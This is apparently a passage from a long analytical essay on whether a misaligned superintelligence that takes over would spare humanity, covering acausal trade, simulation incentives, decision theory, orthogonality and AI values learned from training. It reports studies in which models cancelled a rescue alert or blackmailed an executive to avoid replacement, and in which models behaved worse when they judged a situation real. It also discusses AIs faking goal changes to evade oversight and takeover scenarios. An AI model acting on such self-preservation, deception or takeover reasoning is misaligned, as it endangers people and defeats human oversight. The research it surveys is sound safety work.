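An AI could expect an outside reward for sparing humans without believing in simulations. If its probes eventually met aliens who cared about other species, it might sell them the humans it had kept. Soares thinks this is a more likely source of help than distant human survivors. He also thinks simulations add little to this kind of trade. An alien civilisation could hide, watch an AI give its makers one star and then reward it with two. Or it could appear openly, give the AI one star in exchange for its makers and give the makers another. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers end up with one.

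However, aliens might be content with scans, which the AI could store using almost no resources. They would have to offer enough extra for living people to make up for the delay. By Ord's lowest estimate of the number of reachable stars, an AI loses about 17 billion stars if it delays by a month. If it saw a 10% chance of meeting a suitable trading partner, that partner would have to offer an extra 170 billion stars, which is only about one part in six billion of what a civilisation as rich as the AI would own.

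The AI would also face a bargaining problem when it met the aliens. It could no longer undo the losses from the delay, so it would gain by accepting any offer worth more than Earth's material. Aliens who knew this could offer very little. The AI should expect to recover its losses only if it expected aliens to be generous or to have a reputation for trading fairly.

Some commenters on Matolcsi's post suggested a kind of insurance among evolved species, in which those that aligned their AIs would pay the misaligned AIs of those that failed. Soares replied that the premiums would be high, because many species might fail for the same reasons, and that the successful species might find it cheaper to recreate the victims in their own simulations than to pay the AIs that killed them. He also wasn't confident that aliens who bought humans would treat them well. Asked what people should expect after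 a takeover, he answered "oblivion", or failing that, something very strange. But after his discussion with Matolcsi, he conceded that the share of aliens who would buy humans because of an agreement, rather than on a whim, wasn't negligible.

### Cooperation without contact

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld describes a form of acausal trade that needs no simulations or identified partner. A large enough universe contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. If one of them decides to take the others' values into account, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding the same. Each can therefore expect to gain from agents it will never meet. Oesterheld recommends that they all pursue one compromise goal that gives weight to every participant's values.

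Suppose a paperclip maximiser would lose 1 unit of value by sparing humanity. If distant agents who value humans cooperate in return, they will make paperclips that give it 20 units. The AI benefits if its decision to spare humans raises the probability that they cooperate by more than 5 percentage points. The decision can raise this probability without causing them to cooperate, because it is evidence of how agents who think as the AI does will act.

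It is doubtful that agents who value humans would think like a victorious misaligned AI. The minds most like its own may be those of other misaligned AIs. A pact among these would lead AIs that want paperclips and AIs that want obelisks to serve each other's goals, and humans would gain nothing unless species that care about survival also took part. Such species might well have built superintelligences that reason much like the paperclip maximiser, but the argument depends on that similarity and nobody has measured it.

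Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) is less specific about the partners. The cosmic host is his term for whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate on the largest scale, which might be advanced civilisations, simulators or even gods. He argues that these beings may have set norms, and that humans have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect those norms. If one of them protected weaker species or creators, an AI might spare humanity to be a good citizen.

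But the host's norms might not favour humans. Bostrom warns against insisting that human values must prevail, and the host might care more about a new superintelligence than about the species that built it. The host might protect humans as one small group among many, which would help them survive but not necessarily govern themselves.

Giving an AI a reason to spare humans would be much easier if humans could choose its goal, as in Bostrom's older "Hail Mary" approach, which Turchin quotes. Programmers would give their AI the goal of following the lead of hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the multiverse, hoping that some of these would want it to be kind. This wouldn't help with an AI that already had some other goal.

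### Observers who want the opposite

If imaginary observers can reward an AI for sparing humans, they can also reward it for killing them. Let G be the reward an AI expects from observers who favour sparing humans, counting both the size of the reward and its probability, and let H be the reward it expects from those who favour destroying them. Sparing humans is worthwhile only if:

G − H > the expected loss from sparing them

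Suppose an AI sees a 5% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers would give it ten planets for sparing humans, a 5% chance that they would give it ten planets for destroying them, and a 90% chance that the world is real and sparing humans would mean giving up one planet. The simulators' rewards cancel out, so the AI destroys humanity to gain the one planet. If the rewards were 1,000 planets for sparing humans and 900 for destroying them, sparing them would gain the AI an expected 5 planets from the simulators and lose it an expected 0.9 in the real world, so it would spare them.

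There is some reason to expect that an AI is more likely to be rewarded for sparing humans than for killing them. Evolved species generally don't want to be exterminated, so those that become powerful have a motive to reward mercy. It is harder to think of anyone who would reward an AI for killing its makers. Matolcsi thinks a successful humanity is among the most obvious candidates to simulate present-day Earth, and has at least as much reason to do so as a misaligned AI would.

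Soares asks why simulators wouldn't instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Both are possible, but neither directly opposes a reward for sparing people, since an AI could make corkscrews on other planets and leave Earth alone. Simulators who wanted to see how fast an AI could expand are a more serious problem, because they would reward it for refusing the delay that sparing humans would cause.

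He also mentions rival buyers in other branches, which would compete with humanity's survivors for the paperclip maximiser's resources. A misaligned AI might, for example, offer it two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples. But that AI would accept staples from any planet, and only Earth has people on it, so the paperclip maximiser could accept both offers by making the staples elsewhere.

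A commenter on Matolcsi's post objected that a misaligned AI that won could also run simulations, and reward young AIs that ignored humanity. If it was far more likely than humans to win, it could reassure its younger self with far fewer simulations than humans would need to worry it.

This would be a weak incentive for a paperclip maximiser, because the victorious AI would turn its planets into paperclips anyway and would have no extra ones to offer. To give its younger self a reason to be ruthless, it would have to threaten to make fewer. The incentive would be stronger for an AI that valued its own survival, because the victorious AI could promise permanent life to every simulated copy that refused to give up power. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. He thinks such an AI might still spare people, because it would lose so little, but would be less likely to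 hand power back to them.

Turchin describes a theological version of the problem, in which a LessWrong user called Darklight argued that a benevolent superintelligence might already rule the universe, so a new AI would be foolish to oppose it. Turchin points out that this argument could go wrong if the AI concluded that the ruler was a rogue AI like itself.

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, tries to avoid this by teaching an AI what its simulators want. The proposal, Simulation Theology, presents our universe as a training ground for human minds. Its creator wants to give these minds work in the world outside, much as engineers train robots in simulation before giving them real bodies. An AI that killed or enslaved people would spoil the training, and the creator might then shut down the simulation with the AI inside. The creator also needs human lives to be free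 and varied, so the AI would have a reason to protect that freedom and variety as well as human survival.

Humans are safe on these assumptions, but a creator who trains minds could just as well be training the AI. Habdank excludes this by stipulating that the creator can extract human minds but not artificial ones, since otherwise the AI might try to take humanity's place. He adds this rule because it would make AIs safer, which isn't evidence that it is true. He acknowledges that a superintelligence might reject the story in favour of a simpler one, or only pretend to believe it.

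Habdank says the belief could be useful even if it is false, and proposes four phases of testing. Researchers would first fine-tune a language model on scenarios based on the theology and measure its honesty. They would then look inside the model for signs of the belief, add the belief to the written principles that guide training, and finally include it from the beginning of training. He reports no results from any phase.

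### AIs that would turn down the deal

Whether an AI acts on these arguments depends partly on its decision theory, the method it uses to compare options. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicts that you will take the second box alone. An agent using causal decision theory compares the effects of each option. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it takes both. An agent using evidential decision theory compares what it would expect if it learned that it had chosen each option. People who take only the second box usually find $1 million, so the agent takes only that box.

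Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory, which also recommends taking one box. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it were deciding the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including inside a predictor.

The deals described above differ in which of these theories they need. An AI that hopes to sell humans to aliens needs none in particular, because the sale would be an ordinary exchange. Matolcsi's plan doesn't require an unusual theory either, as long as the AI doesn't know whether it is in a simulation, because if it is, sparing humans causes the simulators to reward it. He gives this as another reason to actually run the simulations. Oesterheld's kind of cooperation does require an unusual theory, because an agent that counts only what its act causes would see nothing to gain from cooperating with strangers whose decisions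 it can't affect.

If an AI is certain its world is real, sparing humans won't cause any reward. Some versions of functional decision theory would still recommend sparing them, because a policy of doing so brings more reward across all the situations the AI might have been in. Causal decision theory wouldn't, which is why Matolcsi wants the AI to commit to sparing humans before it finds out whether its world is real.

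A superintelligence might not adopt the more cooperative decision theories. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, explains why their theory has struggled to gain acceptance in academic philosophy and why the referee thinks it is wrong. Training or competition wouldn't necessarily favour such a theory either. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, agents who follow acausal theories won't necessarily acquire more resources, even though those theories do best by their own standards.

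Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on these questions in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some questions had answers that all decision theorists accept, while others covered disputes between theories. Attitudes varied considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across kinds of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory.

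This is mildly encouraging for acausal cooperation, since evidential reasoners can treat their own choices as evidence about what distant agents will choose. But the models were answering written questions about imaginary cases, and they are now old. Matolcsi thinks an AI might understand his argument and still refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen. He guesses that an AI with so little patience for abstract reasoning would also struggle to take over the world, but notes that some shrewd human politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously.

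## Would trained AIs care about human survival at least a little?

An AI that cared a little about people for their own sake wouldn't need a bargain, a rival or an unseen observer to make it spare humanity. This concern would be part of its final goal, so it would persist even if humans stopped being useful. An indifferent AI would have no such concern, so how much this protects humanity depends on how often training produces AIs whose goals involve humans, and on what those AIs want for them.

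### A trillionth of the budget

In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that an AI that cared only slightly about humans could still spare them, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. He thinks most people would give up far more than a trillionth of what they have for things they barely value. His examples include helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting well-known gods who probably don't exist.

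Christiano also expects AIs to have messy preferences. Developers adjust an AI until it performs well on many tasks rather than writing a goal into it, and they can't fully predict what it will want afterwards. He thinks this is part of what makes alignment hard, but it also leaves room for minor concerns that nobody planned. Humans made the AI, dealt with it and looked like important actors in its world, so he sees many ways it might come to care about them slightly. He could understand someone putting the chance that it does at 50%, but not at 10%.

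How much an AI must care about human survival to keep people alive depends on whether its concern grows with its resources. Suppose one AI always sets aside a billionth of everything it could ever reach for keeping people alive. By Ord's figures, that is enough to make up for a five-year delay, however much the AI could reach. Suppose another AI values humanity's survival as much as the paperclips it could make from a million stars. Even a month's delay would lose it about 17 billion stars, so it would serve its own goals better by killing everyone.

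Many people resemble the first AI, because they give more to charity as they get richer. An AI that measured everything on one scale could easily resemble the second. Christiano's comparison with human spending is therefore most convincing if each of an AI's drives keeps some control over the AI's resources. This is more likely if the AI's preferences are as untidy as he expects.

### Concern that survives reflection

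Soares replies that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means concern that would remain after the AI had become as capable as possible and had thought its goals over. On this view, the hard part is getting a superintelligence to care at all about actual people and what is good for them, and developers who could do that could presumably make it care a lot.

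Soares refers readers to "the fragility of value", Yudkowsky's idea that the future could lose nearly all its worth if just one important part of human values were missing. This is a better argument against expecting a wonderful future than against expecting survival, because an AI could completely misunderstand art, friendship and fairness and still leave people alone.

However, his reply mainly addresses the hope that developers could aim for slight concern and reliably get it. Christiano claims that slight concern may well appear by accident. Things that nobody can produce on purpose can still happen often. For example, no parent knows how to design a sense of humour, but most children develop one.

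In his other reply, on accidental concern, Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he thinks it might then build an improved imitation of us, which he counts as killing us. A commenter on his post explains how this could happen. An AI that cares about something to do with humans may keep them alive and well while it is fairly weak, but may no longer do so once it is very capable. For instance, an AI that likes being thanked has to help people at first, but could later build creatures that do nothing but thank it.

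Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in their book's online supplement, which answers the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They say there are many ways an AI could end up with slightly human-like preferences, and most of them wouldn't give humanity even a slightly nice future. They also warn against treating niceness as a single scale. In their view, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and we can't expect it to hand over a decent share of the universe as a nice person would.

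An AI that wanted imitation humans might build them on other planets and leave the originals alone. But it would need a separate reason to spare the originals, because the imitations would satisfy its liking for human-like creatures just as well if the originals died. Someone who loves a friend won't accept a more amusing replacement, because they care about that particular person. Slight concern protects us only if the AI cares in this way about the people who already exist, and also cares about what they want.

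### Slight dislike, or a wish for improvements

Christiano's point that tiny preferences would decide whether humanity survives also applies to slight dislike. One of the main reasons he gives why an AI might kill humanity is that it "may just not like humans very much".

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the AIs that take over slightly prefer people as they are, 20% slightly prefer them gone, 20% would rather change them and 30% don't care. If each AI would give up at least a millionth of its resources to satisfy any preference it has, and sparing humanity takes a billionth, only the first 30% leave people unharmed. Reducing the resources needed to spare humanity to a tenth of that would change none of these decisions, because the AIs that want people gone or altered wouldn't preserve them even if it took no resources at all.

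Training could quite easily give an AI a wish to change people. An AI rewarded for solving people's problems might prefer people who always have problems that are easy to solve. One that learned to avoid upsetting anybody might prefer people who can't get upset. Either might keep billions of human bodies alive, but with minds most of us wouldn't want. Training on helpful behaviour seems less likely to produce a dislike of people, but an AI could pick that up from the many texts that describe humanity as a plague on the planet.

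### How humans treat endangered species

Humans already have this kind of power over other species, and most people care about those species at least slightly. In 1982 only 22 California condors remained. Although condors have almost no economic use, the US government and several zoos captured the last wild birds, bred them, and released their offspring. There are now more than 500, most of them in the wild. By common estimates, the world spends more than $100 billion a year on biodiversity, which is roughly a thousandth of world output and a billion times the share that Christiano has in mind.

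People who cared slightly about a species have often acted too late to save it. Tasmania's government paid bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. It protected the species in 1936, about two months before the last known thylacine died in a zoo. In 2009 Australia approved a plan to breed the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat, in captivity. By then searchers could find only one, which they failed to catch, and nobody has detected the species since. Greenblatt may be right that an AI would keep better track of its minor concerns, but it might also destroy humans' habitat much faster than people destroyed the bats'.

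Many extinctions are weaker evidence against Christiano's view than they seem. People have destroyed habitats mostly by turning them into farmland, and farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land. Saving every species would mean giving up a large share of what we have. Extinctions caused by farming are therefore better evidence about a young AI still confined to Earth than about a patient one that can reach other galaxies.

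Soares draws a different lesson from conservation. He thinks humans who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way would leave an imitation of it.

Our treatment of animals we like gives him some support. American bison have recovered to hundreds of thousands after hunters nearly exterminated them, but most now live in commercial herds and many carry some cattle DNA. People are so fond of dogs that there are hundreds of millions of them, compared with a few hundred thousand grey wolves. But because buyers like flat faces, breeders have given pugs faces so flat that many of the dogs struggle to breathe.

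But liking dogs hasn't stopped people from wanting wolves too. Hunters had wiped out Yellowstone National Park's wolves by the late 1920s, and in 1995 the US government began bringing them back. Humans have kept the original alongside the altered version when the original needed little and some people valued it for itself.

The result would be much worse if an AI actively disliked humans. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and the virus now officially exists only in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. An AI that saw humans as a disease might similarly keep only a few of them as samples, which would be the lowest degree of preservation.

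Human concern for animals comes partly from instincts that evolved for looking after children and companions. AIs have no such history, so we can't use our record of conserving animals to predict how often they will care about us. But today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and researchers have begun to measure the models' preferences.

### How language models value human lives

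Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of written outcomes and made them choose. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented the options in both orders and repeated the questions, to estimate how often each model preferred one outcome to another. They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², chosen to fit this formula as closely as possible:

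P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap between two outcomes' utilities into a probability. With no gap, the model picks x half the time. If the gap equals the square root in the formula, it picks x about 84% of the time. In larger models, a single set of utilities predicted the choices better. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, also became rare, making up less than 1% of the triples tested in the largest.

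To find out how a model traded lives against each other, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to its utility for saving N lives of a given kind:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Two numbers of lives are equivalent if they give the same U. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which applies a similar method to newer models, repeats a larger gap from the original research, in which GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones.

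These biases are disturbing, but they don't show that GPT-4o lacks even slight concern for Americans. An AI that gave some people a twentieth of the weight it gave others would still be far above a threshold of a billionth. The shape of the curve may matter more. Taken literally, with b set to zero, the curve makes 10,000 lives worth 40% as much as eight billion. An AI with that utility would have a strong reason to save a small population and much less reason to save everyone else. Nobody should rely on a fitted curve that far, but the example shows how an AI could value human lives and still accept billions of deaths.

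The exchange rates also depend on the question's odd wording. The models had to say which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, so a model could treat a rescue as news about the world instead of something it was choosing to bring about. With a reworded question, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences persist when a model is doing a task. They asked five models about 50 outcomes, posing each question either by itself or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The broad order of outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings (1 would mean an identical order). But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings,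 and human life was among the least stable categories.

For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was about 2.5 times the lowest. The rate between money and human lives typically varied by a factor of 1.9. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

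A factor of 2.5 is small for the slight-concern argument, since a concern a thousand times stronger than necessary would still be 400 times stronger than necessary after weakening that much. The change of order in Claude's answers is more worrying, because an AI might face that same choice between people's lives and its own goals. Trhlik and colleagues also say they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.

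Other dilemmas give mixed results. In *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), Google's Gemini consistently chose to save a stranger from a burning building instead of an irreplaceable artefact. DeepSeek's model sometimes chose a vault of artefacts over people, reasoning that the artefacts had more "long-term value". An AI that reasoned this way about a galaxy's worth of artefacts would be dangerous even if it had no hostility towards people.

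### When a person stands in the model's way

A model's stated preferences may not match what it does. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models gave very similar answers to questions about values, but that understanding a value didn't reliably lead to acting on it.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested a much harsher conflict. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read emails and act without asking anyone. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model became trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen. An automatic alert would bring rescuers, but the model could cancel it. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time, leaving the executive to die.

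Anthropic deliberately made the scenario artificial and left the models few ways to protect their goals without hurting anyone. It also set a person's life against the model's continued operation and its assigned goal, which is a much harder test than the one in Christiano's argument. A model that cared only slightly about people would fail this test, but might still spare humanity once it was secure and had almost nothing to gain by killing. The result is therefore better evidence about how many people an AI might kill during a takeover than about what it would do with the survivors.

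Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power.

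More recent assessments of general behaviour are somewhat more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. But a model can avoid risky actions because training has made it cautious, so this is only indirect evidence that it cares about people.

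Tests like these can show that training on human writing produces systems that usually treat saving lives as important. This makes it harder to believe that humans would be completely irrelevant to any AI built by similar methods. But today's models can't build a creature they would like better than a human, so their choices don't show whether they care about people or about something that people happen to provide.

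The tests also can't show what a model would want after reflection. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' preferences change with how the options are presented. The paper explains that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can repeatedly charge it for trades that bring it back to where it started. A superintelligence would have good reason to make such preferences consistent, and nobody knows whether a slight concern for people would remain afterwards.

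### Values learned from human writing

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to expect more than slight concern. Language models learn to predict what people write, and people's values influence what they write. A model therefore absorbs many values along with knowledge, without anyone having to list them. For example, the likely completions of "Killing innocent people is" are all condemnations. Heylighen similarly argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how to use it.

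On this account, an AI can't examine every possible intermediate step, so it needs a sense of which steps are sensible and acceptable, as well as how well they serve a final goal. Heylighen calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ different forms. People cope with so many possibilities by using many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention to what matters and limit one another. Heylighen thinks an AI that pursued a single goal above all else would lose this guidance and become less intelligent. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

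This supports Christiano's expectation that trained AIs will have mixed preferences, and makes human survival likely to be one of them. The argument about intelligence is less convincing. Heylighen himself estimates that chess allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, yet AlphaZero learned which moves to consider without learning any human values, because its only goal was to win. Chess is far simpler than the real world, but the example shows that an agent can learn what is relevant to a single goal without caring about anything else.

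Imitating human writing also doesn't guarantee kindness, since people portray murderers and tyrants as well as condemning them. In Anthropic's server room scenario, models trained on a great deal of moral advice still cancelled the rescue. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding success at long tasks, and an AI can succeed at those in ways no human author would have recommended.

Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". They have no drive to survive or dominate, and their goals come from their users, so he thinks we needn't worry that they will want to exterminate us. But he also says that, outside conversations with users, these preferences don't persist the way biological values do. An AI that had taken over the world would already have gone beyond what its users wanted, so Heylighen's main reassurance would have failed. Humanity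 would then depend on preferences he considers less firmly rooted than human values.

Those values also vary less from one AI to another than human values do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the answers of 47 human participants varied widely, while the models' answers fell into two tight clusters. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspect this is because they learn from overlapping texts. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), models' moral judgements are closer to those of American participants than to those of Chinese ones, with no sign that models built in China are an exception.

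This similarity matters if several AIs share power, because one that cared about humans could bargain with the others for Earth's safety. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 50% chance of caring enough to do so. If those chances are independent, the chance that none of them cares is about one in 1,000. If they all inherit the concern from the same training, or all lose it in the same way, the chance is one in two.

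## Is the case compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and which goals does it cover?

The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Because it concerns only which goals are possible, it is compatible with the shared-interest thesis, which holds that many of those goals would, in a particular world, give a superintelligence reason to keep humanity alive. Similarly, people in London can choose to travel almost anywhere abroad, and most of them will still go through an airport.

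Bostrom relies on the same distinction. He says the orthogonality thesis doesn't make a superintelligence unpredictable, and he lists three ways to predict what one will do. We might know the goal its designers gave it. If someone made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. Or we might work out which means would serve almost any goal. He thinks this last method works better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice those means. Soares uses it to predict that an indifferent AI would kill us, but the arguments from trade, bargaining and simulators, which conclude that such an AI might not, rest on it too. The argument from slight concern is closer to Bostrom's point about inheritance, except that the AI might inherit motives from human writing instead of a human brain.

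If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't be confident that intelligence alone will make an AI care about humans. Bostrom writes that an artificial mind need not intrinsically value the things evolved creatures care about, such as food, offspring or reputation, "not even to the slightest degree". He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. For example, an AI that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

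*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two readings of the orthogonality thesis. It could mean that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, or that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. The second reading conflicts with Christiano's expectation that training will often leave an AI with some concern for people, but Bostrom's definition supports only the first, which is compatible with that expectation.

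### Could a superintelligence think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for extinction uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that AI could escape human control, which requires general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. They accept both premises in these senses, but an argument that switches between the senses is invalid. They think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if it is also about general intelligence, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

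Müller and Cannon's main example is a superhuman program for the board game Go. In the usual story, the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad in itself. If it can think beyond the board to find threats, they see no principled reason why its thinking should stop there.

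Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could certainly consider this thought but might reject it. A superintelligence could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject the idea because it is intelligent. If an AI values only winning at Go, a world without humans is no worse by its own measure as long as it wins the same number of games.

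Häggström applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and it will nearly always make more by keeping its present goal. If it switched because it judged preserving ecosystems worthier, that would show that its goal had never been simply to make paperclips.

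This reply is convincing for an AI that has one clear goal and knows what it is. But Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI with the untidy preferences Christiano expects may be more like a person in this respect. Reflection could then change what it wants, though it might come to care less about humans rather than more.

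The shared-interest thesis doesn't depend on Müller and Cannon being right. A Go program that can reason about the world outside the game and see humans as a threat can also see that a war might destroy it, or that a rival might one day treat it as it treated humans. These are instrumental reasons to spare people, just as the threat is an instrumental reason to kill them. It would be arbitrary to assume that an AI will notice every instrumental reason to kill people and none to spare them.

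Heylighen challenges the orthogonality thesis on evolutionary grounds. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence and values develop together. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a reason to think AIs are different. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a score, and developers can choose almost any score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. However, Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could also come from training on almost any score.

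### When an AI gains by changing its goal

Häggström allows for special cases in which an AI would change its final goal. Suppose a stronger AI orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees to change because obeying would result in more paperclips.

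In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a scenario in which such a change saves humanity. A paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to turn off. It would like to promise to look after them, but they could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity, because people it didn't care about would rightly fear it, and makes its code easier to read so that humans can check the change. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

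Such a change is normally worthwhile only if the AI expects to do better by its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe. Suppose it would make 100 paperclips if it survived with its old goal and 50 if it survived with the new one. If its programmers are 90% likely to turn it off without the change and 10% likely with it, the AI can expect to make 10 paperclips by keeping its old goal and 45 by changing it. But if it could fake the change and have more than a 45% chance of surviving, it would do better to fake it.

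An indifferent AI could therefore come to care about people for their own sake, and would still care after humans lost the power to turn it off. But it has this reason to change only while humans can threaten it and can tell a real change from a fake one, which they can't yet do reliably.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in any environment, while the weak version says that almost every such combination is possible in some environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. How much an AI would change its goal depends on how powerful the other agents are. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would keep its goal, since it wouldn't need to care how others treated it. If a few other agents were strong enough to matter, it would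 probably change its goal somewhat. If many equally advanced AIs competed so fiercely that falling slightly behind meant death, each would give up almost all of its original goal for one that helped it influence the others.

Humans' prospects are best when an AI has a few powerful neighbours. Miller and colleagues suggest that even an AI with no equal in the solar system might expect to meet equals elsewhere, and that its treatment of life on Earth could show them what it values. Under the fiercest competition, no AI could look after humans without falling behind the others. The AIs could all keep more of their original goals if they agreed to limit the competition, but each would have a reason to break the agreement.

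Later goal changes could also undo earlier ones. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies and both adopt a goal that values the two products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal too. They agree because peace will let them make many more thumbtacks, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. An AI could lose its concern for humans in the same way. Miller and colleagues say that it could protect itself by refusing any change that would set back its original goal. But if that goal was only to make paperclips, refusing such changes would not protect humans.

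An AI might remove one of its reasons to spare humanity. Miller and colleagues think it might want to make itself immune to Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands resources by threatening an enormous harm that they almost certainly can't carry out. If it did this by ignoring all very small probabilities, it would also ignore any simulators it thought very unlikely to exist.

### Would it discover that killing us is wrong?

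Some people hope that a superintelligence will discover objective moral truths and act on them. This would be a separate route to human survival, because it doesn't depend on the AI's initial goals or on whether humans are useful to it. Häggström calls the conditions for it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths would have to exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act accordingly (a strong form of moral internalism).

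Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards moral internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

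Even the strong form of internalism may not help. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. A strong internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't make the killing any less likely. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI might be very good at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them.

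According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that sensitivity to morality may develop together with sensitivity to other features of the world, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, it may be hard to build an AI that is brilliant at everything except morality. Dung replies that an AI could understand morality perfectly without caring about it. This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but it is weaker against the claim that training usually produces moral understanding and moral concern together, which is closer to Railton's view.

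An AI that did what was objectively right might still not spare us. Häggström points out that if only pleasure mattered, such an AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure. Human brains would then be a poor use of material. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it and say that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

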